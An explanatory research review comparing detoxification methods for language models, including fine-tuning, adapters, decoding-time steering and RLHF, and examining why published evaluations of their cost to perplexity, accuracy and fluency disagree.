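An adapter is a small trainable addition to each layer of the model. It compresses the layer's hidden state into a shorter list of numbers, expands it again and adds the result to the original hidden state. Before training, the adapter's output is almost zero, so the model behaves like the base model. Training changes only the adapters.

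In the 530-billion-parameter model, each hidden state has 20,480 numbers, which the adapter compresses to 1,024. One adapter in each of the 105 layers would add about 4.4 billion weights, less than 1% of the model's total. Unless marked otherwise, all rows in the table use three passes and 50,000 documents for SGEAT. The adapter runs instead stopped when their toxicity roughly matched that of full fine-tuning.

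| Treatment of the 530-billion-parameter model | Toxicity probability | Held-out perplexity | Average accuracy | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 6.27 | 64.6% | 76.9% |
| SGEAT | 43% | 7.86 | 62.6% | 71.8% |
| SGEAT, 100,000 documents | 41% | 7.92 | 62.0% | 71.2% |
| SGEAT, five passes | 39% | 9.63 | 58.8% | Not reported |
| SGEAT with adapters | 41% | 7.22 | 63.3% | 75.9% |
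| DAPT | 49% | 7.32 | 63.4% | 70.7% |
| DAPT with adapters | 49% | 6.69 | 63.7% | 71.9% |

Five passes lowered the largest model's toxicity probability by 20 points, about as much as three passes did for the 8.3-billion-parameter model. But the largest model's perplexity rose by 54% and its average accuracy fell by 5.8 points, compared with 13% and 0.9 points for the smaller model. The largest model ended up with higher perplexity and lower average accuracy than the untreated 8.3-billion-parameter model.

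Doubling the number of documents worked much better than repeating the same ones. It lowered toxicity probability by a further two points and raised perplexity by less than 1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the damage from extra passes to overfitting, where the model learns the particular training documents too closely. They also found that early training reduced toxicity quickly with little effect on perplexity, and that later training gave a worse trade-off. Three passes over a small corpus may therefore be too many for a very large model.

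The adapter results suggest that much of the extra degradation at 530 billion parameters comes from how the researchers updated the model. SGEAT with full fine-tuning raised perplexity by 25% in the largest model and 13% in the 8.3-billion-parameter one. With adapters, the increases were 15% and 13%. The largest model also lost 1.0 point on LAMBADA with adapters, compared with 5.1 with full fine-tuning.

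However, some of this advantage may come from the stopping rule. Full fine-tuning ran for a fixed three passes, while the adapter runs stopped at a chosen level of toxicity. If full fine-tuning ran too long, stopping it earlier might have reduced the damage without adapters. Adapters also did little for LAMBADA accuracy after DAPT, and accuracy remained five points below the base model's.

Prefix-tuning also leaves the original weights unchanged. It trains a set of vectors that the model processes before the prompt, as if they were extra tokens. It worked less well than adapters when Wang and colleagues compared the two on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, using the DAPT documents.

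| Training method, 1.3 billion parameters | Toxicity probability | Held-out perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 10.18 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43% | 10.40 |
| Adapters, compressed to 256 numbers | 46% | 10.34 |
| Adapters, compressed to 1,024 numbers | 45% | 10.39 |
| Prefix of 128 vectors | 49% | 10.35 |
| Prefix of 512 vectors | 50% | 10.56 |

The longest prefix was worse than full fine-tuning on both measures. Wang and colleagues suggest that a long prefix adds irrelevant context to every prompt. They also note that their adapters had about twice as many trainable weights as prefixes with the same size setting, which gave adapters an advantage. Adapters also had no clear benefit over full fine-tuning at this model size, so they seem to help mainly with very large models.

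### When larger models lose less

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reports the opposite trend for a different kind of training, which reduced the accuracy of small models but not of large ones. On tests without solved examples in the prompt, the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters became more accurate.

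To collect data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), crowdworkers talked to a model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. A second model, the preference model, learned to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to write replies that the preference model scored highly, with a small penalty for moving away from the language model's original probabilities.

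The tests included LAMBADA and HellaSwag, which Wang and colleagues also used, as well as MMLU, science questions and TriviaQA. RLHF improved the large models' accuracy on every test except TriviaQA, but when the prompts included solved examples, the two largest models were on average about as accurate as before.

The difference between the two kinds of test suggests that RLHF mostly helped the models identify what a question required. A base model can also learn this from solved examples in the prompt, which eliminated its disadvantage. The programming results support this interpretation. RLHF improved the largest models' code and worsened the smaller models' code, but prompting the base code model with a few examples worked slightly better than RLHF.

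Bai and colleagues trained their models to be helpful and harmless at the same time, so better instruction-following could have hidden a loss from the harmlessness training. They also defined harm more broadly than toxicity, including, for example, help with planning a bank robbery. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that removing abuse from a large model's output leaves the model no worse in other ways.

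Their preference models provide more direct evidence about the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, the models' accuracy at picking the more helpful reply fell by 7.4% at 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% at 52 billion. This supports the idea that larger models can learn both aims more easily, although preference models only score replies and don't write them.

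Bai and colleagues report only accuracy for these tests, and perplexity might have made RLHF look worse. They say that RLHF typically makes a model's output distribution much narrower. A narrower distribution gives less probability to many of the words that people use, so held-out perplexity could rise even as accuracy improves. Wang and colleagues found that average accuracy worsened much less than perplexity at 530 billion parameters.

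Bai and colleagues suggest that the small models may also have been at a disadvantage, because the feedback was collected mainly with 52-billion-parameter models, so the replies resembled what the largest model would write. They also found that their multiple-choice format, which lists the possible answers in the prompt, tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

However, other preference-training results also suggest that larger models can degrade less. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an earlier Anthropic study, reports that modest interventions helped larger models more and did not compromise their performance. In Li and colleagues' study of DPO across languages, output perplexity also rose less for the larger version of BLOOM than for the smaller one.

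Bai and colleagues cite research showing that larger models are less prone to catastrophic forgetting, and expect this to partly explain their results. This explanation fits only part of what Wang and colleagues found. A model that forgets less should keep more of its toxicity during DAPT, as the 530-billion-parameter model did, but it should also keep more of its ability to predict ordinary text, and that model's perplexity rose. Overfitting to a small set of documents would explain the rise.

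### Models of similar size in 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues tested decoding-time methods only on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. PPLM computes gradients for every token, so they estimate that running it on the largest model would take 280 GPUs, compared with 16 for ordinary text generation.

Lu and colleagues, who proposed UNIDETOX in 2025, tested several older methods on more recent models, including LM-Steer, Task Arithmetic and the anti-expert-only version of DExperts. LM-Steer adjusts the vector that represents each token, using a transformation learned from toxic text. Task Arithmetic fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model's weights.

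The table gives the reported output perplexities of different models at the same strength setting. A dash marks a combination with no reported value.

| Model | Base model | LM-Steer, strength −0.0011 | DExperts, strength 1.8 | Task Arithmetic, strength 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 17.28 | – | 69.27 | – |
| OPT-6.7B | 17.30 | 52.35 | 25.92 | 25.81 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.69 | – | – | 275.51 |
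| LLaMA2-7B | 8.56 | 10.16 | – | 72.77 |

LM-Steer tripled OPT-6.7B's perplexity but raised LLaMA2-7B's by only 19%, although the two models are almost the same size. Task Arithmetic, by contrast, raised OPT-6.7B's perplexity by about half and multiplied LLaMA2-7B's by 8.5. Which model's perplexity rose more therefore depended on the detoxification method, and parameter count cannot explain the differences.

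The same strength setting probably changes each model by a different amount. LM-Steer and Task Arithmetic learn a separate toxic direction for each model and multiply it by the strength setting, so a longer direction produces a larger change. Also, LLaMA2-7B's starting value is low partly because Lu and colleagues used that model as the scorer.

UNIDETOX avoids separate settings by fine-tuning every model on the same text from GPT-2 XL. The table shows MMLU accuracy after this treatment, at the higher of two learning rates, and after fine-tuning on ordinary GPT-2 XL text not designed to reduce toxicity.

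| Model | Base model | After ordinary GPT-2 XL text | After UNIDETOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 32.1% | 32.2% | 31.4% |
| OPT-6.7B | 34.4% | 34.2% | 30.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 39.3% | 34.5% | 34.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.7% | 37.8% | 36.3% |

All three larger models lost more accuracy than GPT-2 XL, but this does not clearly show that the cost grows with size, because training on ordinary GPT-2 XL text caused most of the same loss in Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B. These two models started with the highest accuracy, and learning from a weaker model's text may have lowered their accuracy towards that model's level. Ordinary text barely affected OPT-6.7B, but UNIDETOX lowered its accuracy by about four points.

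Which part of a model is changed can also matter more than the model's size. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) reports the effects of switching off model components that contribute to toxic output. On prompts from ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences and polite rewrites, switching off components in the feed-forward layers raised Llama 3.2 3B's perplexity from 12.96 to 135.37. Switching off attention components, which combine information from different tokens, lowered perplexity slightly, from 11.95 to 11.35. On RealToxicityPrompts, the feed-forward intervention raised perplexity only from 8.92 to 10.90.

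Perplexity rose less for the smaller Gemma 2B under the feed-forward intervention on ParaDetox, from 16.23 to 45.65. However, the paper reports perplexities ranging from 7.65 to 32.46 for Gemma on this dataset before any intervention. An untreated model should have the same perplexity each time on a fixed test, so the variation probably comes from differences in the sampled text. Many of the smaller changes could therefore be noise, though a tenfold increase is hard to explain that way.

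Recent work gives some support to the claim that larger models need more detoxification data. Zhang and colleagues generated training pairs for SRD from 3,000, 6,000 and 20,000 prompts and found that extra data reduced toxicity most in the models with more parameters. However, the models ranged only from 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, and they came from different families and generations, so differences in training could have produced the same pattern.

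## Why did papers reach different verdicts on the same method?

DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts each seem to do little damage to fluency, perplexity or diversity in some tests and considerable damage in others. The table collects their results, and each cell gives the paper and the base model. An arrow runs from the base model's score to the detoxified model's, and a dash means that none of the papers covered so far reports a result.

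| Measure | DAPT | PPLM | GeDi | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | Liu and colleagues, GPT-2 Large: 25.45 → 31.21 | Liu and colleagues, GPT-2 Large: 25.45 → 32.58 | Liu and colleagues, GPT-2 Large: 25.45 → 60.03 | Liu and colleagues, GPT-2 Large: 25.45 → 32.41 |
| Held-out perplexity | Wang and colleagues, 1.3 billion: 10.18 → 10.40 | Xu and colleagues, GPT-2 medium: 2.1 times the base model's on WAE tweets | Xu and colleagues, GPT-2 medium: nearly infinite at the default strength | Wang and colleagues, 1.3 billion: 10.18 → 19.87; Yang and colleagues, GPT-2 Large: 22.79 → 45,707 |
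| Dist-3 | Liu and colleagues, GPT-2 Large: 0.85 → 0.84 | Liu and colleagues, GPT-2 Large: 0.85 → 0.86 | Liu and colleagues, GPT-2 Large: 0.85 → 0.83 | Liu and colleagues, GPT-2 Large: 0.85 → 0.84 |
| Human ratings | Xu and colleagues, GPT-2 medium: no less fluent | Xu and colleagues, GPT-2 medium: less fluent; Welbl and colleagues, 1.4 billion: grammar 0.98 → 0.98 | Xu and colleagues, GPT-2 medium: less fluent; Krause and colleagues, GPT-2 XL: quality 3.23 → 3.44 | Liu and colleagues, GPT-2 Large: equally fluent; Yang and colleagues, GPT-2 Large: fluency 3.86 → 3.71 |
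| Downstream accuracy | Wang and colleagues, 1.3 billion: 54.3% → 54.7% | – | – | Wang and colleagues, 1.3 billion: 54.3% → 46.2% |

The rows for output perplexity, Dist-3 and downstream accuracy each come from a single paper, so methods can be compared fairly directly within them. The rows for held-out perplexity and human ratings draw on different papers, which vary in base model, test text and sometimes the method itself.

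### DExperts with and without its safeguard

Liu and colleagues rank DExperts among the most fluent methods they tested, while Wang and colleagues call its loss of quality concerning. Each verdict fits its own paper's figures, because the two papers measured perplexity on different text. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to score the text each method generated, and found almost the same perplexity for DExperts (32.41) and DAPT (31.21). Wang and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out text, where DAPT raised it by 2% and DExperts by 95%.

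The difference in base models doesn't seem to explain why the two papers disagree. When Yang and colleagues measured perplexity on WikiText-2 for the base model that Liu and colleagues used, the disagreement became much larger.

| GPT-2 Large | Output perplexity | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.45 | 22.79 |
| DExperts | 32.41 | 45,707 |
| UDDIA | 22.64 or 26.92, depending on the threshold | 1,580 |

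The choice of perplexity measure alone can reverse a verdict. On one base model, DExperts raises output perplexity by 27% but multiplies held-out perplexity by about 2,000. UDDIA appears to improve on the base model by one of these measures but is 69 times worse by the other.

The two perplexities weight texts differently, but a gap this wide probably has a more specific cause. The perplexity of 45,707 is finite, so Yang and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, must have left out the safeguard that restricts DExperts to tokens in the base model's nucleus when it generates text.

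Suppose the base model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5, and the expert assigns each plausible word the same probability as the anti-expert does. An irrelevant token has a base probability of one in a million, but the expert gives it 10,000 times the probability that the anti-expert does. With α = 2, DExperts multiplies this token's weight by 100 million, raising it to 100, while all the other tokens together weigh about 1. After rescaling, the correct word has a probability of 0.5/101, or about 0.005, and the loss on that word rises by 4.6. During generation, the nucleus would exclude the irrelevant token, and the correct word would keep at least its original probability.

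Extreme ratios are plausible for tokens that rarely occur in either helper's training text, because the helpers' estimates for those tokens are based on little data. Yang and colleagues offer the related explanation that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned both helpers on online comments, which moved them far from the kind of text that GPT-2 was trained on.

This also fits the much smaller increase that Wang and colleagues found. They used the DAPT model as their expert and trained their anti-expert on 150,000 toxic web documents, so both helper models stayed closer to ordinary web text. Their test text also came from the base model's pretraining corpus. Both papers tested the DExperts formula, but with different helper models.

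UDDIA also loses its safeguard in the held-out test, because its retries depend on the perplexity of a finished continuation and the held-out text is already written. Yang and colleagues therefore adjusted the upper half of the layers throughout. In a smaller test on generated text, UDDIA's output perplexity was 47.08 without retries and 22.40 with them, at almost the same toxicity. The version that produced the 1,580 figure therefore writes noticeably less predictable text than the version in the paper's main results.

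A held-out perplexity of 45,707 is a poor estimate of DExperts' fluency, but it does show that this fluency depends heavily on the nucleus restriction. Loosening that restriction to get more varied text will probably make the text less fluent.

### Does held-out perplexity favour fine-tuning?

Yang and colleagues object that comparing fine-tuning with decoding-time methods on held-out perplexity might be unfair. They argue that decoding-time methods take their signals only from helper models or classifiers trained on a different kind of text, such as online comments, while fine-tuning methods have access to extra data and require extra training. They also treat open-ended writing as a task in its own right, which makes the perplexity of generated text the natural test.

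Part of this objection is testable, because researchers have tried both approaches with both kinds of training text. The table shows the change in held-out perplexity.

| Method | Trained on web documents | Trained on online comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +2% (Wang and colleagues, 1.3 billion) | +13% (Wang and colleagues, 1.3 billion) |
| DExperts | +95% (Wang and colleagues, 1.3 billion) | About 2,000 times (Yang and colleagues, GPT-2 Large) |

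Both methods do worse with comments, so Yang and colleagues are right that the training text matters. But the training text can't explain the difference between the methods in the web-document column, because the expert in DExperts there is the same DAPT model that raised perplexity by only 2% on its own. The damage came from combining the models. The figure for DExperts with comments comes from a different base model and test text, so its exact size is weak evidence about the effect of the comments.

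DExperts also needs training. Liu and colleagues trained its two helper models on about 102 million tokens of comments in one pass, and DAPT on about 63 million tokens of web text in three passes. With large helpers, DExperts took 0.33 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.09 for the base model or DAPT. The argument about extra training applies better to UDDIA, which needs only PPLM's small classifier.

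The missing safeguards are a better reason to distrust the comparison. One could score only the words of the human text that fall inside the base model's nucleus, and rescale both models' probabilities over the same set of tokens. This would test DExperts as people use it, but it would ignore the less predictable words, where detoxification may do much of its harm.

The point about open-ended writing is reasonable for a system that only continues stories. It is less convincing for a chatbot, which must also understand what users write, including words it would never produce itself.

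### GeDi at strengths 100 times apart

Krause and colleagues' raters scored GeDi's text at least as high as the base model's. In the DExperts paper's detoxification experiments, GeDi has the highest output perplexity of any method. Xu and colleagues found that GeDi's held-out perplexity was nearly infinite at the default strength, ω = 30, so they reduced ω to 0.3 to get usable numbers.

GeDi's formula uses ω as an exponent, which is why ω had to be reduced a hundredfold, from the default of 30 to 0.3. Suppose GeDi's helper model gives a word in a harmless tweet a non-toxic probability of 0.1 and gives the alternatives 0.5. The word's weight relative to the alternatives falls by a factor of 5 to the power ω, which is 1.6 at ω = 0.3 and about 10²¹ at ω = 30. If this happens to one word in ten, the tweet's perplexity rises by about 5% at ω = 0.3 and about 125-fold at ω = 30.

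Krause and colleagues used greedy decoding, which hides much of this distortion because it always picks the top-ranked token. Liu and colleagues instead sampled from GeDi's distribution, which lets lower-ranked tokens into the text. Xu and colleagues also sampled, drawing from the 50 most probable tokens.

Part of GeDi's perplexity of 60.03 may come from a penalty on repeated words rather than from detoxification. Liu and colleagues ran GeDi with its recommended settings, which include this penalty. Their listed settings for PPLM turn it off, and the settings they shared across all methods don't mention one. Repetition makes text easier to predict, so suppressing it should raise perplexity even without detoxification. The penalty may also have contributed to GeDi's higher Dist-1. Running the base model with the same penalty would have shown how much of the perplexity increase it causes.

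Xu and colleagues may also have measured perplexity and collected human ratings at different GeDi strengths. They took each method's settings from its original paper, apart from the sampling rule, and mention reducing ω to 0.3 only for perplexity. The crowdworkers who found GeDi less fluent and less topical therefore probably read text generated at ω = 30. If so, the perplexity figures greatly understate the damage to the probabilities used to generate that text.

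### Several corpora under the name DAPT

The term DAPT refers to a training procedure but doesn't specify the corpus. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText, while Xu and colleagues used non-toxic comments from the Civil Comments dataset. Wang and colleagues also tried non-toxic comments, but list that result under the dataset's name, Jigsaw, rather than DAPT. In the DExperts paper, the non-toxic expert on its own is also a model fine-tuned on comments.

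| Base model | Measure | Web documents | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (Liu and colleagues) | Toxicity probability | 52.0% → 36.0% | 52.0% → 46.4% |
| GPT-2 Large (Liu and colleagues) | Output perplexity | 25.45 → 31.21 | 25.45 → 40.61 |
| 1.3 billion (Wang and colleagues) | Toxicity probability | 59% → 43% | 59% → 61% |
| 1.3 billion (Wang and colleagues) | Held-out perplexity | 10.18 → 10.40 | 10.18 → 11.51 |

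In both papers, the model fine-tuned on comments ended up more toxic than the one fine-tuned on web documents, and its perplexity rose more. This agreement is fairly strong evidence because the papers used different base models, collections of comments and kinds of perplexity. For GPT-2 Large, the comments had a worse effect even though the model was trained on them for only one pass, compared with three passes over the web documents.

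Xu and colleagues' DAPT results, including the disproportionate effect on AAE, therefore apply to the more damaging version. Fine-tuning on filtered web documents might harm AAE less, or in a different way, but their experiment doesn't show whether it does.

The corpus doesn't fully explain the different verdicts on DAPT. Even with web documents, DAPT raised output perplexity by 23% in one paper and held-out perplexity by only 2% in the other. No paper covered here reports both measures for DAPT on one base model, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the measure and how much from the model. Yang and colleagues' appendix separated the two for DExperts.

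### PPLM and a few broken texts

In the DExperts paper, PPLM raised output perplexity by 28% but lowered the toxicity probability only from 52.0% to 51.8%. Gehman and colleagues had found PPLM the most effective method in their main comparison. The two studies disagree about whether PPLM works at all, which affects how to judge its perplexity increase, since the same increase is easier to justify when toxicity falls a lot than when it barely changes.

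The settings could explain why PPLM barely reduced toxicity in Liu and colleagues' tests. PPLM's original classifier didn't fit GPT-2 Large, so they trained a new one. They then chose the step size and number of steps by testing combinations on only 20 non-toxic prompts, because PPLM took 25 seconds per continuation. Yang and colleagues later got a similar result on 175 prompts, with toxicity falling only from 71.4% to 70.9% while output perplexity rose from 24.57 to 34.95. But they also used GPT-2 Large and built on Liu and colleagues' DExperts code, so they may have used the same settings. PPLM may work poorly on this model, or it may just need a larger step.

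The mean also makes PPLM's fluency hard to judge. When Liu and colleagues used it to control sentiment, its mean perplexity was 142.11 for positive text and 181.78 for negative text, compared with 29.28 for GPT-2. They attribute the high means to occasional continuations with extremely high perplexity. If ordinary continuations had a perplexity of 30 and broken ones 5,000, one broken continuation in 44 would raise the mean to about 142. They were also unable to repeat the search for good settings on the sentiment prompts.

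Liu and colleagues don't report whether broken texts caused the smaller rise in their detoxification results, but very few would have been enough. PPLM generated 25,000 continuations in that test. If 36 of them had a perplexity of 5,000 and the rest were as predictable as the base model's, the mean would rise from 25.45 to about 32.6. A slight loss of fluency in every continuation would give the same mean but be harder for a developer to fix than 36 broken texts, which could be discarded.

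### The same method on different text

Even within one paper, with one base model, a change of prompts can reverse the result. Yang and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue 2,019 pairs of prompts in AAE and WAE, from the collection of tweets that Xu and colleagues also used. These are the output perplexities:

| Model | WAE prompts | AAE prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.63 | 60.22 |
| DAPT | 38.19 (+43%) | 51.41 (−15%) |
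| DExperts | 33.78 (+27%) | 73.09 (+21%) |

DAPT does more damage than DExperts on WAE prompts, but with AAE prompts it seems to improve on the base model. The improvement is doubtful, because DAPT may have continued AAE prompts in the mainstream English of its web documents, which would be easier for a GPT-2 scorer to predict. A speaker of AAE might see this as a failure to follow the style of the prompt.

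*Where Does Toxicity Live?*, the 2026 study of switching off toxic components, has a more extreme example. Its method runs 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral prompts through a model and averages each layer's activations (the numbers it passes on) separately for the two sets. It labels the layers where the averages differ most as toxic and shrinks their output while the model generates text. Full deactivation multiplies the output by 1 − s, where s is the strength setting, and a gentler version, dampening, multiplies it by 1 − s/2.

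Fully deactivating feed-forward layers raised the perplexity of Llama 3.2 3B by only 22% on RealToxicityPrompts (8.92 to 10.90) but more than tenfold on ParaDetox (12.96 to 135.37). Two papers that each tested on only one of these datasets could have reached opposite verdicts on how much the method harms the model.

The two runs may have differed in more than the test text. The method selects layers separately for each model and dataset, so it may have switched off different layers in each run. This is consistent with the paper's explanation, which attributes the jump to deactivating layers that are critical to the model's structure. Measuring perplexity on both sets of text, with the layer selection from ParaDetox held fixed, would separate the two causes.

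The paper also states that perplexity changed by less than 10 in all other configurations, but for Gemma 2B on ParaDetox it went from 16.23 to 45.65. Dampening may well be safer than full deactivation, even though this claim is too broad.

### Comparing methods at equal toxicity

Many published comparisons use one strength setting per method. Suppose method A has a toxicity probability of 15% and an output perplexity of 45 at its default setting, while method B has 30% and 32. Method A looks more damaging. But if a weaker setting gives A a toxicity probability of 30% at a perplexity of 28, A does less damage for the same reduction in toxicity. To compare methods this way, researchers have to run each one at several strengths, plot toxicity against damage, and compare the curves at the same toxicity.

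Liu and colleagues drew such a curve for DExperts, with α between 1.0 and 2.2, and found a smooth trade-off. Yang and colleagues added a curve for UDDIA by varying the perplexity threshold for its retries. If output perplexity had to stay below 27, UDDIA was less toxic than DExperts at its weaker settings. If higher perplexity was acceptable, DExperts at α = 2.0 reached the lowest toxicity. Neither method is better overall, so two papers could fairly recommend different ones. UDDIA's advantage at low perplexity also comes partly from its retries, which select text by almost the same measure as output perplexity.

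Fine-tuning has no strength setting, but the length of training can serve as one. After three passes over its documents, SGEAT left the 530-billion-parameter model less toxic than DAPT but with higher perplexity, so those results don't rank the two methods. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured both methods after one and five passes, and added a version of DAPT with the same number of documents as SGEAT. After one pass, the SGEAT model was substantially less toxic at the same perplexity.

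Their results for the 1.3-billion-parameter model include another pair of systems with similar toxicity, although they don't present it as a matched comparison:

| System | Toxicity probability | Held-out perplexity | Average accuracy | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGEAT with rejection sampling | 21% | 11.19 | 54.4% | About 4 times the base model's |
| DExperts | 18% | 19.87 | 46.2% | About 3 times the base model's |

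This comparison is much fairer than the one between DExperts and DAPT, because DAPT left the toxicity probability at 43%. At similar toxicity, SGEAT with rejection sampling does far less damage than DExperts by both measures. The gap is probably somewhat smaller in practice, because neither test includes the filter's effect on the system's output or the nucleus restriction that limits the damage from DExperts.

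Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022), in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, made the trade-off between toxicity and fluency a main result. Their method needs no separate helper models. For each new token, it runs GPT-2 three times: on the text alone, on the text after a passage of kind sentences, and on the text after a passage of abusive ones. It then reweights the base probabilities much as GeDi does:

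$$P_{\text{new}}(x_t)\propto P_{\text{base}}(x_t)\left(\frac{P_{\text{kind}}(x_t)}{P_{\text{kind}}(x_t)+P_{\text{abusive}}(x_t)}\right)^{\omega}$$

The abusive passage is about 900 tokens long and nearly fills GPT-2's 1,024-token context window. Wingate and colleagues therefore compressed both passages into short sequences of trained vectors that affect the model's predictions in almost the same way as the original text. For each version, they varied ω and plotted expected maximum toxicity against perplexity under the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

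At a given perplexity, the compressed passages generally gave lower toxicity than the full ones, and those compressed to one, two or four vectors were often the best. Compression therefore improved the trade-off between toxicity and perplexity. Comparing the versions only at the same ω would not have separated this improvement from the effect of stronger steering, which compression can also cause.

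The same value of ω also had less effect on larger versions of GPT-2. An experiment that held ω constant across model sizes would therefore make large models look less damaged only because the method changed them less. This is a good reason to compare methods at the same level of toxicity rather than at the same setting.

The choice of scorer still affects the results after matching. Wingate and colleagues scored text with GPT-J, while Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, so the two papers' curves are not directly comparable. Wingate and colleagues also describe PPLM as the best decoding-time method then available, although it had barely reduced toxicity in the DExperts experiments.

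A sweep also needs a check that the output is still coherent. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* includes a second method that edits the weights of selected layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, a strength of 5 in five layers lowered the share of outputs that the classifier PolyGuard flagged as unsafe from 37.8% to 32.2%, and raised WikiText-2 perplexity from 22.17 to 24.83. A strength of 20 in ten layers lowered the share to zero and raised perplexity to 9,297. The paper recognises that the zero reflects incoherent text, but a comparison on toxicity alone would rank this configuration first.

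### When the toxicity scores change

Comparing methods at equal toxicity only works if a given score means the same thing in every experiment. Perspective API is updated regularly, so the same text may get different scores in different years.

For their main comparison, Yang and colleagues copied the toxicity results for DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts from the 2021 paper and scored UDDIA's text themselves in 2022. By those figures, DExperts has a toxicity probability of 12.8% and UDDIA 17.2% at its higher threshold. Some of the 4.4-point gap could come from changes in the classifier. Such changes are less likely to affect their sweep, because they ran DExperts again for it and presumably scored both methods' text at about the same time.

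A small update can greatly change the toxicity probability because that measure depends on a threshold. Suppose an update lowers every score by 0.03, and 10% of prompts have a highest score between 0.50 and 0.53. The toxicity probability falls by 10 percentage points without any change in the text. Expected maximum toxicity falls by only 0.03, so it is the more stable measure for comparisons across years. This example is hypothetical, because nobody has published the size of the actual changes in any of the papers compared here.

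Updates to Perspective API can change the methods as well as their toxicity scores. DAPT trains on the 2% of documents that the API rates least toxic, and SGEAT keeps the half of its generated documents with the lowest scores. If the scores change, the same selection rules pick different documents. A team that repeats an old experiment exactly as described could end up with a different model and a different perplexity.

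Switching classifiers can have a larger effect than updating one. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* scored the same outputs with LlamaGuard and PolyGuard. Before any editing, LlamaGuard flagged 2.2% of Llama 3.2 3B's outputs and PolyGuard flagged 37.8%. After edits to the attention layers, the outputs seemed to improve by LlamaGuard's scores but worsen by PolyGuard's. The paper attributes this to PolyGuard also penalising refusals and evasive answers. Two methods whose outputs score as equally toxic on one classifier may therefore score far apart on the other, which would change the result of a comparison at matched toxicity.

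PolyGuard's figures also vary between runs. The paper lists the unedited Llama model at 37.8% in one row and 39.8% in another, so a two-point difference between methods could be noise.

Researchers who saved their generated texts can avoid the problem of classifier updates by rescoring them all with one version of a classifier. They can use Perspective API for this only until it closes at the end of 2026. After that, they will need a classifier that anyone can download and keep unchanged, and they will have to score the base model's text with it too.
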